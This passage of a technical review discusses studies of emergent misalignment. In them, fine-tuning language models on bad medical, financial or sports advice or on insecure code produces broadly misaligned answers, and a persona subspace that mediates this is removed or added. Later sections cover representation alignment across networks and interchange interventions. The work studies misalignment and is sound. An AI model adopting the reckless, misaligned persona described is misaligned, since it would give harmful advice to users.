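Nadaf replies that style overlaps more across domains because a casual tone looks much the same in medicine and in code, and tests instead whether the persona directions lie inside the style directions. After combining the four domains, the overlap between the persona and style subspaces was 0.182, so about 82% of the persona subspace lay outside the style subspace. About 90% lay outside the topic subspace. This is a good answer to the objection that persona is only style, though 0.182 is still over 100 times its random null. It does not rule out some effect of wording, because the persona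 instructions all inserted a descriptor into the same sentence.

### Holding the subspace out and putting it in

Nadaf then tested whether the subspace affects behaviour, using a version of it at layers 18, 24 and 30.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Same operation with a random subspace or vector |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on bad advice, no intervention | 27.7% | – |
| Remove the subspace throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
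| Remove it from an already fine-tuned model | 27.9% to 17.8% | 28.2% |
| Add it to the untouched model, at the highest dose that left answers coherent | 45.4% | 0.0% |

The second row can't show that the subspace turns narrow misbehaviour into broad misbehaviour, because the model also didn't learn the narrow behaviour it was trained on. It gave bad medical advice in 90.2% of its answers on the training subject without the intervention, and in none with the subspace removed. Without that behaviour, the model had nothing to generalise to other subjects.

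Even the loss of the narrow behaviour is hard to interpret. Both measures use the same judge's alignment score. An answer counts as broadly misaligned if it scores below 30 on other subjects, and as bad advice if it scores below 50 on the training subject, so anything that raises alignment scores everywhere will push both measures to zero. Nadaf acknowledges this, and also that the intervention may have removed the ability to represent any bad character. The random subspace is also a weaker control than it seems, because it matches the number of dimensions removed but not how much of the model's activity they carry.

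Adding the subspace to the model before fine-tuning gives cleaner evidence. As the amount added increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and then 45.4%, while a random vector of the same length had no effect. This shows that the subspace can cause broad misbehaviour and was present before any training on bad data. Removing it from the fine-tuned model is a better test of whether it actually causes that model's misalignment, and doing so eliminated only 36% of the misalignment (95% interval 17% to 52%). The rest may come from other parts of the model, or the removal may have been incomplete.

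The subspace also revealed little about where in the weights the behaviour came from. When Nadaf removed it from the weight updates instead of the activations, 26.6% of answers were still misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the removal.

### What to compare an agreement of 0.90 with

Nadaf also compared three published fine-tunes of the same 14B model, trained on medical, financial and sports advice. Each fine-tune shifts the activations relative to the starting model, and a sharing index measures how closely the directions of the three shifts agree. The index averaged 0.90 over 24 layers.

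The cosine between two random vectors has an expected size of about 0.014. But the directions of the shifts in fine-tuned models are constrained, because the shifts pass through the layers of one network. Suppose that later layers multiply activity along one axis by 5 and leave a second axis unchanged. Two fine-tunes learn unrelated things, and at an early layer one adds the change (1, 1) and the other adds (1, −1), which is perpendicular to it. The later layers turn these changes into (5, 1) and (5, −1), which have a cosine of 24/26, or 0.92.

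An empirical null accounts for such effects by repeating the measurement where there is no reason to expect agreement. Fine-tuning often trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights frozen. Nadaf describes the null both as the agreement between random adapters matched to the real ones and as the agreement after resampling the shifts so that they no longer correspond. The two procedures could preserve different features of the data, so it matters which one produced the figure.

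The measurement also removes a component common to all the shifts, and this removal can itself create agreement. If we subtract the average of three vectors from each of them, the remainders sum to zero, so they can't all be perpendicular to one another. The null therefore has to go through the same subtraction as the data, and it did. The null fell from 0.16 to 0.11, while the real fine-tunes stayed at 0.90.

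| Comparison | What it shares with the bad-advice fine-tunes | Sharing index |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | Number of dimensions | 0.014 |
| Random adapters or resampled shifts | Also the network and the steps of the analysis | 0.11 |
| Fine-tunes on good advice in the same format | Also the training procedure and the format | Not reported |
| The three bad-advice fine-tunes | | 0.90 |

The empirical null is eight times as high as the random one, and the result is still well above it. But neither null involves training on text, so comparing the result with them can't show whether the three models' directions agree because of the bad advice or because all three models learned to answer requests for advice.

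Another of Nadaf's experiments shows how much the missing row could matter. Nadaf trained one model on a mixture of bad data from all four domains and another on a harmless mixture of the same size. The bad data raised the log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers by 128.2 nats (units of natural logarithm), and the harmless data raised it by 115.2, so nine tenths of the increase was not due to the data being bad. Although the two models looked very similar on this internal measure, they behaved quite differently. When they wrote their own answers, a judge found 26.9% of the first model's misaligned and 1.0% of the second's.

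### Three fine-tunes of one checkpoint

The three fine-tunes in Nadaf's comparison started from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). That checkpoint already encoded nearly all the information in the fine-tuned models. All three inherited any directions it had for reckless authors or for giving advice, so they did not arrive at the same structure independently.

In the earlier Bayesian example, an accident of the first dataset had a starting probability of 0.4 and only a 0.01 chance of recurring. If the accident came instead from how that one checkpoint developed, it would recur in each fine-tune of the checkpoint with probability 0.9, the same as a causal encoding or a by-product. Its probability would then stay at 0.4 however many fine-tunes showed the pattern.

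Fine-tunes of one checkpoint amount to little more than a single observation for the claim that misaligned models in general share a direction. Nadaf makes a narrower claim, that fine-tuning on different bad datasets draws on a structure already present in this checkpoint. Comparing the checkpoint's fine-tunes is the right test of that claim, because their common starting point is part of the explanation. But the checkpoint had already been trained as an assistant, so the subspace could come from that stage or from the original training on text. The subspace overlaps the model's general direction for behaving as an assistant, with a cosine of 0.565, though misalignment still fell to 0.0% when Nadaf excluded that direction from the subspace.

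Haseeb and Tahir compared the attention heads that write the misalignment direction in different models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on each of the three advice datasets, then ranked 368 heads in each model by how strongly they pushed activations towards that direction. Three heads were in the top five in all three models. If the top fives were random, the expected number of shared heads would be about 0.001.

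Random choice is again too easy a standard, because the heads have the same connections and nearly the same weights in every fine-tune, and the three runs used the same learning rate and random seed. The researchers also computed all three misalignment directions from the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical model. Each pair answered a single prompt, which avoids the problem with open-ended questions, but any peculiarity of the medical model's prose enters all three directions. The researchers had a fourth model, fine-tuned on good medical advice, but they report no ranking of its heads, which would show which of the three heads have anything to do with bad advice.

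Their interventions are more persuasive. They replaced each model's top five heads with the starting model's versions and counted misaligned answers to nine questions.

| Fine-tuned on | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads from the same layers replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

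Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tune into another. The transplants recovered 59% to 119% of the effect that the recipient's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers, so the heads are partly interchangeable between advice models. They acknowledge that, because the fine-tunes share a starting model, the results can't establish whether any of this recurs in other architectures or training runs.

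The table of cosines from Li and colleagues is in one respect a better replication than any of these, because Olmo and Qwen were trained separately. The two models' directions can't be compared directly, but in both models, prose datasets give similar directions, and the similarity breaks down when the format changes to code.

### Whether the two accounts can both be right

The measurements of Li and colleagues and of Nadaf conflict less than their conclusions do. All three fine-tuned models that agreed at 0.90 were trained on prose advice, and Li and colleagues also found high agreement for that kind of data. Insecure code was the exception in both papers. When Nadaf fine-tuned on one dataset at a time, 1.8% of answers were misaligned after insecure code, compared with 14.9% after medical advice, 15.2% after sports advice and 29.9% after financial advice. In another experiment, insecure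 code produced fewer misaligned answers to the eight original questions (1.8% to 5.2%) than the same code with an educational framing (4.5% to 8.0%), the reverse of the well-known original result.

Together, the papers support convergence only among fine-tunes of one checkpoint on data in similar formats. They are also consistent with the starting model already containing a representation that can mediate much of the misbehaviour. They don't support the claim that every misaligned model shares a single direction.

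Nadaf's results do not establish that code belongs with the rest, although the persona subspace for code overlapped the other three at 0.48 to 0.52. That subspace comes from a model that had not been fine-tuned, reading answers about code under instructions that describe the writer. The overlap does not measure how activations shift in a model fine-tuned on insecure code, which is where Li and colleagues found the −0.04.

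Geometrically, both findings could hold in one model. A four-dimensional subspace can contain four perpendicular directions, so the medical and insecure-code directions could have a cosine of zero and both lie entirely inside the persona subspace. Removing the whole subspace would then reduce misalignment in both models, while removing one direction would reduce it in only one. Nobody has measured how much of the insecure-code direction lies in such a subspace. Even if all of it did, that would not explain the rise to 15.28%.

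Li and colleagues disagree more directly about personas, concluding that fine-tuning does not give a model a general evil persona. They compared four models fine-tuned on insecure code with the same models before fine-tuning, which were either told to act evil or shown eight examples of evil answers in the prompt. In the fine-tuned models, harmfulness fell with distance from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.75. The average correlation was −0.08 with the instruction and +0.43 with the examples.

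The average correlation for the evil instruction combines opposite results, +0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo. The fine-tuned Olmo model's correlation was −0.65, so in Olmo the instruction produced the pattern that is supposed to distinguish fine-tuning from a persona.

The argument also counts only against a persona that is equally active on every prompt. A fine-tuned model could adopt a reckless persona more strongly on prompts that resemble its training data, and its harmfulness would then fall with distance from that data, as Li and colleagues observed. Consistent with this, Nadaf's fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to some questions, while nearly half of its answers to others were misaligned. Measuring how far each prompt's activations shift along the persona subspace would test the idea, since the shift should be smaller for prompts farther from the training data.

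A further experiment could combine the two methods by fine-tuning one model on the medical dataset in prose and another on its code version, each with and without the persona subspace. If the subspace encodes recklessness, removing it should reduce misalignment in both models, but if it mostly encodes advice-giving, the effect should be much smaller in the model trained on code. The experiment would need a measure of the narrow behaviour that doesn't depend on the alignment score, such as whether the rewritten functions still return the false medical rules.

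## Separately trained networks: the same structure in different coordinates

Unlike fine-tunes of one checkpoint, networks trained from different random initialisations don't start from the same weights, so a shared starting point can't explain a pattern that appears in several of them. But the pattern is hard to recognise, because two such networks can compute exactly the same function with very different activations.

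### Two units, three networks

Suppose network A uses two hidden units to decide whether to eat an apple. The average ripe apple produces the activations (3, 1) and the average unripe one produces (1, 3). The output is the first activation minus the second, and the network eats the apple if the output is positive. Networks B and C compute the same output from different activations.

| Network | Ripe | Unripe | Output weights | Outputs | Ripeness direction |
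|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (1, −1) | 2 and −2 | (0.71, −0.71) |
| B, units swapped | (1, 3) | (3, 1) | (−1, 1) | 2 and −2 | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| C, activations rotated by 45° | (1.41, 2.83) | (−1.41, 2.83) | (1.41, 0) | 2 and −2 | (1, 0) |

The ripeness directions of A and B have a cosine of −1, so a probe moved unchanged from A to B would rank the apples in reverse order. The cosine between A and C is 0.71. A single unit encodes ripeness in C, so whether a representation counts as distributed can depend on the coordinates.

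The swap in B is an example of the shuffling mentioned earlier, which is always possible because the next layer adds up the units' contributions. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general formula. Training doesn't favour any particular order. *From MLP to NeoMLP* (2024) points out that if you shuffle the hidden units of a random starting network, then train the original and the shuffled copy identically, the results differ only by that shuffle.

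The rotation in C works only if the next step takes weighted sums of the activations. Many layers first apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, such as setting negative activations to zero. That would turn C's (−1.41, 2.83) into (0, 2.83), and the output for unripe apples would be 0 instead of −2.

Transformers contain both situations. The feed-forward units apply such a function, so reordering them preserves what the network computes, but rotating them generally doesn't. The residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to, passes through weighted sums, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) includes rotating it among the changes that preserve what the network computes.

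Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, points out that rotating the residual stream leaves a network's computation exactly unchanged only if the learned gains are first moved into the neighbouring weights. The network applies these gains to each unit, after rescaling the stream, before a layer reads it. If the gains stay in place, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 allow only reorderings and sign flips, so unit 17 in one network could match unit 203 in another with its sign flipped. When Sweeney scrambled models in this way, a matching procedure that ignored sign flips recovered about half of the units, while one that accounted for them recovered every unit.

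### Comparisons that survive a change of coordinates

The simplest comparison matches individual units. Researchers run both networks on the same inputs, correlate every unit in one with every unit in the other, and look for the best matches. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Matching units can undo a swap but not a rotation. If A's two units vary independently and by the same amount, each unit in C has a correlation of only 0.71 with its best match in A.

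Both changes preserve the similarities between inputs. Multiplying the ripe and unripe averages entry by entry and adding the products gives 6 in all three networks. Representational similarity analysis uses such similarities, but it compares whole layers and doesn't identify which direction in B corresponds to a given direction in A.

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment does identify it, by estimating the rotation. Let the rows of A and B now be the two networks' activations for the same inputs, after subtracting each network's average. The alignment is

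$$R=\arg\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\ \lVert AQ-B\rVert_F$$

where the condition on Q allows rotations and reflections but no stretching. Q can't change the length of any row, so minimising the distance is the same as maximising the trace of QᵀAᵀB. If AᵀB has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the answer is R = UVᵀ. A direction w in the first network then becomes Rᵀw in the second. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists the method's requirements, which include equal numbers of units, a linear relation between the networks, and paired examples.

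With many dimensions and few inputs, this alignment succeeds too easily. If 50 inputs produce perpendicular activations of equal length in each network, some rotation maps the first set exactly onto the second, even when the pairing of inputs is scrambled. Researchers therefore need to test the rotation on inputs they did not use to fit it, and to repeat the fit with scrambled pairs.

*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) reports both controls for probes that detect whether a video-language model has seen enough of a video to answer. Across 42 ordered pairs of models, transferred probes had a median score of 0.71 with the fitted rotation, 0.50 with scrambled pairs, 0.50 with a random rotation and 0.47 with no rotation. Probes transferred with the fitted rotation kept about 90% of the score of the target model's own probe, so the rotation recovered a real correspondence between the models' representations.

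### Neurons and features that find a partner

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues made an early measurement of matched units in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). They used 100 million tokens of text to compare feed-forward neurons in five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random initialization. For each neuron, they found its best correlation in each of the other four models and averaged the results. The best of tens of thousands of candidates can correlate well by chance, so they subtracted the same average for randomly mixed neurons. The difference exceeded 0.5 for 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) in the medium-sized model and for 4.2% in the small one.

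These universal neurons usually had clear interpretations, such as firing on one letter, after a comma, or in medical text. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that removing them significantly raised the models' prediction error, so they are unlikely to be by-products. The right comparison is with removing other neurons that have equally large weights, because Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons tend to have large weights.

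An exact rotation can't explain the low percentages, because these neurons are in the layers that allow only reordering. The networks do distribute computation differently across their neurons. They may still encode the same variables in different combinations of neurons, which matching neurons one at a time would miss.

Sweeney found a similar contrast in the residual stream. Models descended from the same base kept 96% to 100% of their coordinates. Only 0.5% to 3.1% of the coordinates had a stable one-to-one match between models from separate training runs, such as Qwen2 and Qwen2.5.

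A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Its encoder computes how strongly each direction is present, and its decoder stores the directions, which researchers call features. Each feature is a combination of neurons, so it is a candidate for a distributed representation.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same language model and data that differed only in their random seed. They used the Hungarian algorithm to match features between autoencoders, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared in Llama 3 8B and 42% in Pythia 160M. When they compared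 nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the others.

The language model never changed here, so the disagreement comes entirely from the measuring instrument. Any comparison of features between two networks includes this error as well. And a feature can go missing even when nothing has. Suppose that one autoencoder uses the three axes of a three-dimensional space as its features, and another uses

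$$\left(\tfrac23,\tfrac23,-\tfrac13\right),\quad\left(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,\tfrac23\right),\quad\left(-\tfrac13,\tfrac23,\tfrac23\right)$$

These vectors are perpendicular, have length one, and span the same space. But the highest cosine between any of them and any axis is 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.7 no feature recurs.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on GPT-2 from 96 different seeds. On average, a feature found by one autoencoder had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, possibly because the model was different and the feature list was shorter; Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with shorter lists. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features occupied a similar subspace in each run, although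 they divided it up differently. Removing them increased the model's prediction error much less than removing stable features, even at four unstable features for every stable one. At least as measured with these autoencoders, the features that recurred more were also more important to the model's predictions.

### An autoencoder moved to a sibling network

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested transfer between nine Pythia-70m networks, each trained from its own random start on the same text. McCann trained an autoencoder on the activations of the first network and used it unchanged to reconstruct those of the others. McCann measured the reconstructions by explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation.

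Without alignment, the average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across layers and was negative from the third block onward. After a Procrustes rotation fitted to paired activations, it rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The networks evidently shared some structure up to a rotation.

It is less clear that the networks share individual features. In an experiment on a much smaller transformer that checks brackets, McCann also gave an autoencoder random noise with the same averages and covariances as the activations. It reconstructed the noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98, compared with 0.976 to 0.990 for activations rotated from sibling networks. A high score therefore mostly requires the activations to spread out along the right directions, and a rotation can achieve this without matching individual features.

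A stricter test is whether a feature fires on the same tokens in both networks. In Pythia, the average correlation between a feature's activity in the two networks rose from at most 0.08 before rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. McCann attributes the dominant part of the firing pattern to rotation, but only 15% to 51% of features, depending on the layer, had a correlation above the modest threshold of 0.5 after rotation.

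McCann also claims that the rotations are uniformly random, with a mean distance from the identity of 31.99. The expected value for a random rotation in 512 dimensions is 32, because

$$\lVert R-I\rVert_F^2=2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R)$$

and the trace of a random rotation is close to zero. The agreement shows that the trace is small, but many non-random rotations have small traces too. The eigenvalues of R also matched those of random rotations, though eigenvalues don't reveal which directions a rotation mixes. And where activations barely vary, noise largely determines the fitted rotation, which could make part of R look random whatever the networks have in common. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, a blog post about the experiment, McCann names this as the claim most in need of scrutiny.

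One result is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. Even before alignment, the best matches between decoder features from different networks had average cosines of 0.91 to 0.93. If the networks differed by a random rotation and the autoencoders were independent, the best of about 4,000 candidates in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of around 0.16. A shared autoencoder seed could explain the discrepancy, because decoder directions that moved little during training would stay similar in any two networks. Paulo and Belrose give a related warning about Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that all started from the same seed.

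The rotation account also predicts that a steering direction from one network will work in a sibling network after rotation. McCann steered only with unrotated directions, so this prediction is still untested.

### Probes carried across, and probes that disagree

Networks can differ by more than a rotation. In a network that sets negative activations to zero, doubling one unit's activation and halving its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. Suppose network D is network A with its first unit rescaled this way. A probe that adds A's two activations has weights (1, 1), and the equivalent probe in D has weights (0.5, 1). But adding (1, 1) to A's activations is equivalent to adding (2, 1) to D's. The direction for reading the variable and the direction for changing it are identical in A but have a cosine of 0.8 in D, whereas a rotation would keep them identical.

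*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tests this with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, measuring a transferred probe's AUROC above chance as a percentage of the target model's own. With a Procrustes rotation, probes kept 80% to 95% in 10 of 12 comparisons. In the other two, which moved sentiment probes into Gemma, they kept 57% and 76%, compared with 86% and 91% for a more general linear map. Moving the probes by the rule for steering directions failed in every comparison into Gemma. A rotation therefore captures much, but not all, of the relation between these models.

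Rotation helped less in *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026), which compared how strongly attention heads in Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B reflect truthfulness. Procrustes alignment raised the correlation between the two models' scores from 0.10 to 0.31. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so heads in the same position may not correspond, and rotating each head's activations can't correct that.

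*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) reports a suggestive case of disagreement between networks. Cadile built probes for empathy in Phi-3, Qwen2.5-7B and Dolphin, an uncensored version of Llama, using texts in which characters either helped someone in distress or kept to their task. At the best layer of each model, the probe's AUROC on 30 held-out texts was between 0.996 and 1.00. Cadile then applied the probes to 12 new texts written by Phi-3. The Phi-3 probe's scores correlated at 0.71 with human ratings of empathy, but the correlation was only −0.06 for Qwen's probe and 0.18 for Dolphin's.

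Cadile suggests that the models encode the same concept in different coordinates. That would explain a failure to transfer Phi-3's direction to Qwen, but the models' layers have 3,072, 3,584 and 4,096 units, so a direction can't be transferred between them without a map. If each probe was applied to its own model's activations, as it presumably was, a rotation can't explain the disagreement, because rotating a model's activations and its probe together leaves every score unchanged.

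With only 12 texts, chance is a better explanation. The 95% intervals run from about −0.61 to 0.53 for Qwen and from −0.44 to 0.68 for Dolphin, so a true correlation of 0.5 would fit both results. The probes may also track different variables. Cadile suspects that Phi-3's probe measures a lack of focus on the task, which would separate the training texts just as well as empathy. The near-perfect AUROCs don't rule this out, because Cadile fitted a new probe in each model and the texts differed in more than empathy. Even among random directions in Phi-3, one in 20 had an AUROC of about 0.86 or higher.

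### In what respects two mechanisms can correspond

Whether two networks have the same mechanism is often too vague a question. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five ways mechanisms can correspond and tests two of them on attention heads that attend to the previous token.

| Respect | What the networks would share | Result across Pythia models |
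|---|---|---|
| Function | A component that does the same job | Not tested |
| Development | The time in training when it appears | Very similar |
| Position | Its layer, or its relative depth | Varied |
| Relations | Its connections to other components | Not tested |
| Configuration | Its region or shape in the space of weights or activations | Not tested |

Trott trained models with nine random seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, Trott measured the average share of each head's attention that went from a token to the one just before it. In all four sizes, heads with strong attention to the previous token emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. They emerged more sharply and slightly earlier in larger models. Their position was less predictable, and in the smallest model they appeared in layer 3 with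 some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

In networks of the same size trained with different seeds, the strongest attention to the previous token followed almost the same curve over training, with an average correlation of 0.99. Between networks of different sizes, the average was 0.95. These figures exaggerate the agreement a little, because any two curves that rise once and then level off will correlate highly. If attention jumped from zero to its final level at step 512 in one network and at step 1,000 in another, their correlation at Trott's 16 checkpoints would still be 0.87.

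Trott considers function the only respect in which two mechanisms must match to count as doing the same thing. However, the study measured where heads attend, not what their attention contributes to the output. It therefore shows that a behaviour recurs at a predictable time, but not whether the heads play the same role.

The five respects also apply to distributed patterns. A truth direction could become readable at the same stage of training in two networks, have the same effect when removed, or keep the same angles to other directions, much as grid cells keep their offsets when the rat changes rooms. Position needs particular care because a concept's direction can change from layer to layer within a single network. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) reports that, across 29 models, the average cosine between a concept's directions at the start and end of the range of layers where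 it takes shape was only 0.285. Comparing the wrong layers could therefore hide a pattern that both networks contain.

### What shared training data can explain

If a pattern recurs in networks trained from separate random starts, it is unlikely to be an accident of one start. The task and the data evidently make the pattern likely to form. The earlier suggestion that unused structure varies between networks has some support from McCann's bracket-checking models, where two nearly unused attention heads accounted for a substantial part of the difference in weights between seeds. If that suggestion is right, finding the same pattern in several networks is better evidence that they use it.

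Networks with separate starts can still share training data. Ten networks that learn from the red-apple orchard could all come to detect redness, and their agreement after alignment would be little evidence that they encode ripeness. The nine Pythia networks and the five GPT-2 networks have this limitation, since each group learned from one collection of text.

Shared inputs can also create agreement, because two networks that read the same sentences will both respond to features such as length and topic. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) measured the strongest correlation achievable between weighted sums of coordinates in two language models. It averaged 0.94 for coordinates linked to a behaviour and 0.67 for coordinates chosen at random, so only the excess over 0.67 is evidence about the behaviour. Running the same analysis on untrained networks would show how much of the 0.67 comes from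 the inputs alone.

Networks trained on different data provide a better test. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares language models that each learned a single language. After one rotation aligned the English and French models, the French representation nearest to an English one was the correct match 98% of the time. For English and Russian, the figure was 99%. The agreement therefore probably doesn't depend on the networks having read the same sentences. However, the texts could still cover the same subjects, and matching whole representations doesn't show that any particular variable has the same direction in both models.

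To test whether a direction tracks ripeness or only colour, a researcher could train several randomly initialised networks on photographs from an orchard where apples redden as they ripen, and several more on photographs from an orchard where they stay green. All the networks would then process the same new photographs, in which colour and ripeness vary independently. If the direction recurs only among networks trained on the same orchard, the training photographs explain it. If it recurs across both orchards and still tracks ripeness in the new photographs, colour is no longer a plausible explanation.

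## Testing a distributed pattern by swapping it between inputs

A ripeness direction could recur in networks trained on both orchards without any of those networks using it. To check whether a network uses it, a researcher can take the direction's value from one photograph, put it into the network's run on another, and see whether the decision changes. This is called an interchange intervention.

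It needs two inputs, a base and a source. The network first processes the source, and the researcher records its score along the direction. The network then processes the base, and the researcher overwrites the base's score with the recorded one before the later layers run. If v is the direction, scaled to length one, the new activations are

$$h'=h_{\text{base}}+(v\cdot h_{\text{source}}-v\cdot h_{\text{base}})\,v$$

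In the four-unit layer from the first section, the average unripe apple had activations (1, 0, 3, 0) and a score of −1, while the average ripe apple had a score of 3. Replacing the unripe score with the ripe one adds 4 × (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5) to the unripe activations, which gives (3, 2, 1, 2), the activations of the average ripe apple. A network that uses the direction should now eat an apple it would have left. If the new score comes from another unripe apple of a different size, the network should still leave the apple. We can therefore predict the decision for each pair of inputs, whereas if we removed the direction, we could predict only that the network would do worse.

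Mini and colleagues swapped whole channels in this way when they copied the cheese channels from one maze into another. Swapping a distributed pattern is harder because the researcher must first find the right direction.

### A rotation of 20 degrees

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and has to decide whether both are true. Its two hidden units compute

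$$h_1=0.94\,x_1-0.34\,x_2,\qquad h_2=0.34\,x_1+0.94\,x_2$$

where 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°. It answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8, which is correct for all four possible inputs.

A plausible algorithm for this task stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, then combines them. The obvious guess is that h₁ encodes the first variable and h₂ the second. To test this, let the base be (false, true) and the source (true, true). If we copy the first variable's value from the source to the base, the algorithm has two true values and outputs "true".

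| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | False |
| Source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |
| Base with the source's h₁ | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.54 | False |
| Base with the source's first rotated coordinate | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | True |

The swap of h₁ fails because each hidden unit mixes both inputs. Rotating the hidden activations by −20° undoes the mixing:

$$y_1=0.94\,h_1+0.34\,h_2=x_1,\qquad y_2=-0.34\,h_1+0.94\,h_2=x_2$$

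In these coordinates the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1). Replacing the base's y₁ with the source's gives (1, 1), and rotating back by 20° gives the last row of the table. The network does store the two inputs separately, but along directions that don't line up with its units.

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap. This network has 16 combinations of base and source. Swapping the rotated coordinate produces the right answer in all 16, for an IIA of 100%. Swapping h₁ produces the right answer in 15, or 94%, even though h₁ is the wrong pattern. The answer shouldn't change in 12 of the 16 combinations, so a swap that did nothing would score 75%. An IIA, like a cosine, is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline.

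### Learning the rotation

In a layer with hundreds of units, nobody can guess the rotation. Distributed alignment search, the method that Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns it:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm, picks one of its variables, and chooses a layer and a number of dimensions k.
2. For many pairs of base and source, the method rotates both sets of activations, replaces k of the base's coordinates with the source's, rotates back, and lets the network finish.
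3. It compares the network's answer with the algorithm's answer after the same swap, and adjusts the rotation to bring them closer.

The network's own weights stay frozen. Only the rotation changes.

Geiger and colleagues first applied this method to a network that receives two pairs of objects and should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The network had 16 units per layer and always answered correctly. They tested three algorithms on its first layer, using eight dimensions for each variable.

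| Variables in the algorithm | IIA |
|---|---|
| Whether the first pair matches, and whether the second does | 1.00 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.90 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 |

Chance is about 0.5. The best score from a search over groups of unrotated units was 0.60 for the first algorithm, so allowing distributed patterns raised the score substantially. The last row is a control, in which the same search over rotations failed to find a variable that the algorithm in the first row does not need at that point. The scores are somewhat optimistic because they come from the data used to fit the rotation and from the best of three runs.

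### A perfect score for the wrong variable

The second network was a version of BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", because a taxi is a car. Negation reverses the direction of the implication. The proposed algorithm had one variable for whether the first of the two differing words entails the second, and another for whether the sentences contain a negation. With 256 of layer 9's 768 dimensions assigned to each variable, the IIA was 100%.

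Geiger and colleagues then searched within those 256 dimensions for a smaller subspace that held the identity of just one of the two words, and found one with 128 dimensions and an IIA of 98%. This casts doubt on the natural conclusion that the 256 dimensions encode entailment.

For example, suppose the base pair is "dog" and "mammal", and the source pair is "animal" and "organism". The first word entails the second in both pairs, so swapping a variable that encodes entailment would change nothing. Swapping only the first word gives "animal" and "mammal", where the entailment fails because not every animal is a mammal. In swaps of this kind, the network's answer almost always matched the new pair. If later layers had used a stored entailment value, the answer would have matched that outdated value instead.

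The 256 dimensions therefore held two words, and later layers computed the relation between them. The original swap scored perfectly because it moved both words, and therefore their relation too. When Geiger and colleagues ran the corresponding check on the network that compares pairs of objects, the IIA was only 0.51, so that network does appear to store whether the first pair matches.

Testing the entailment pattern on more sentences wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because a given pair of words has the same relation in every sentence. The second search exposed it by creating combinations of activations in which the old relation no longer matched the words.

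### Quotients that the network computes and ignores

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested whether a network uses variables that probes can read from it. They trained transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B, where D gives the digit's position, counting from zero on the right. The answer is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D}\right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For N = 255, B = 10 and D = 1, the steps give 10, 25.5, 25 after rounding down, and a remainder of 5. Three networks with different random seeds averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base they had not trained on.

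The probes suggested that the networks follow the formula. The table gives R², the share of a quantity's variation that a linear probe accounts for, at the best position and layer. The last column gives the R² for predicting the quantity directly from N, B and D.

| Quantity | From activations | From N, B and D |
|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| N/Bᴰ | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| N/Bᴰ, rounded down | 0.96 | 0.50 |
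| Answer | 0.94 | 0.33 |

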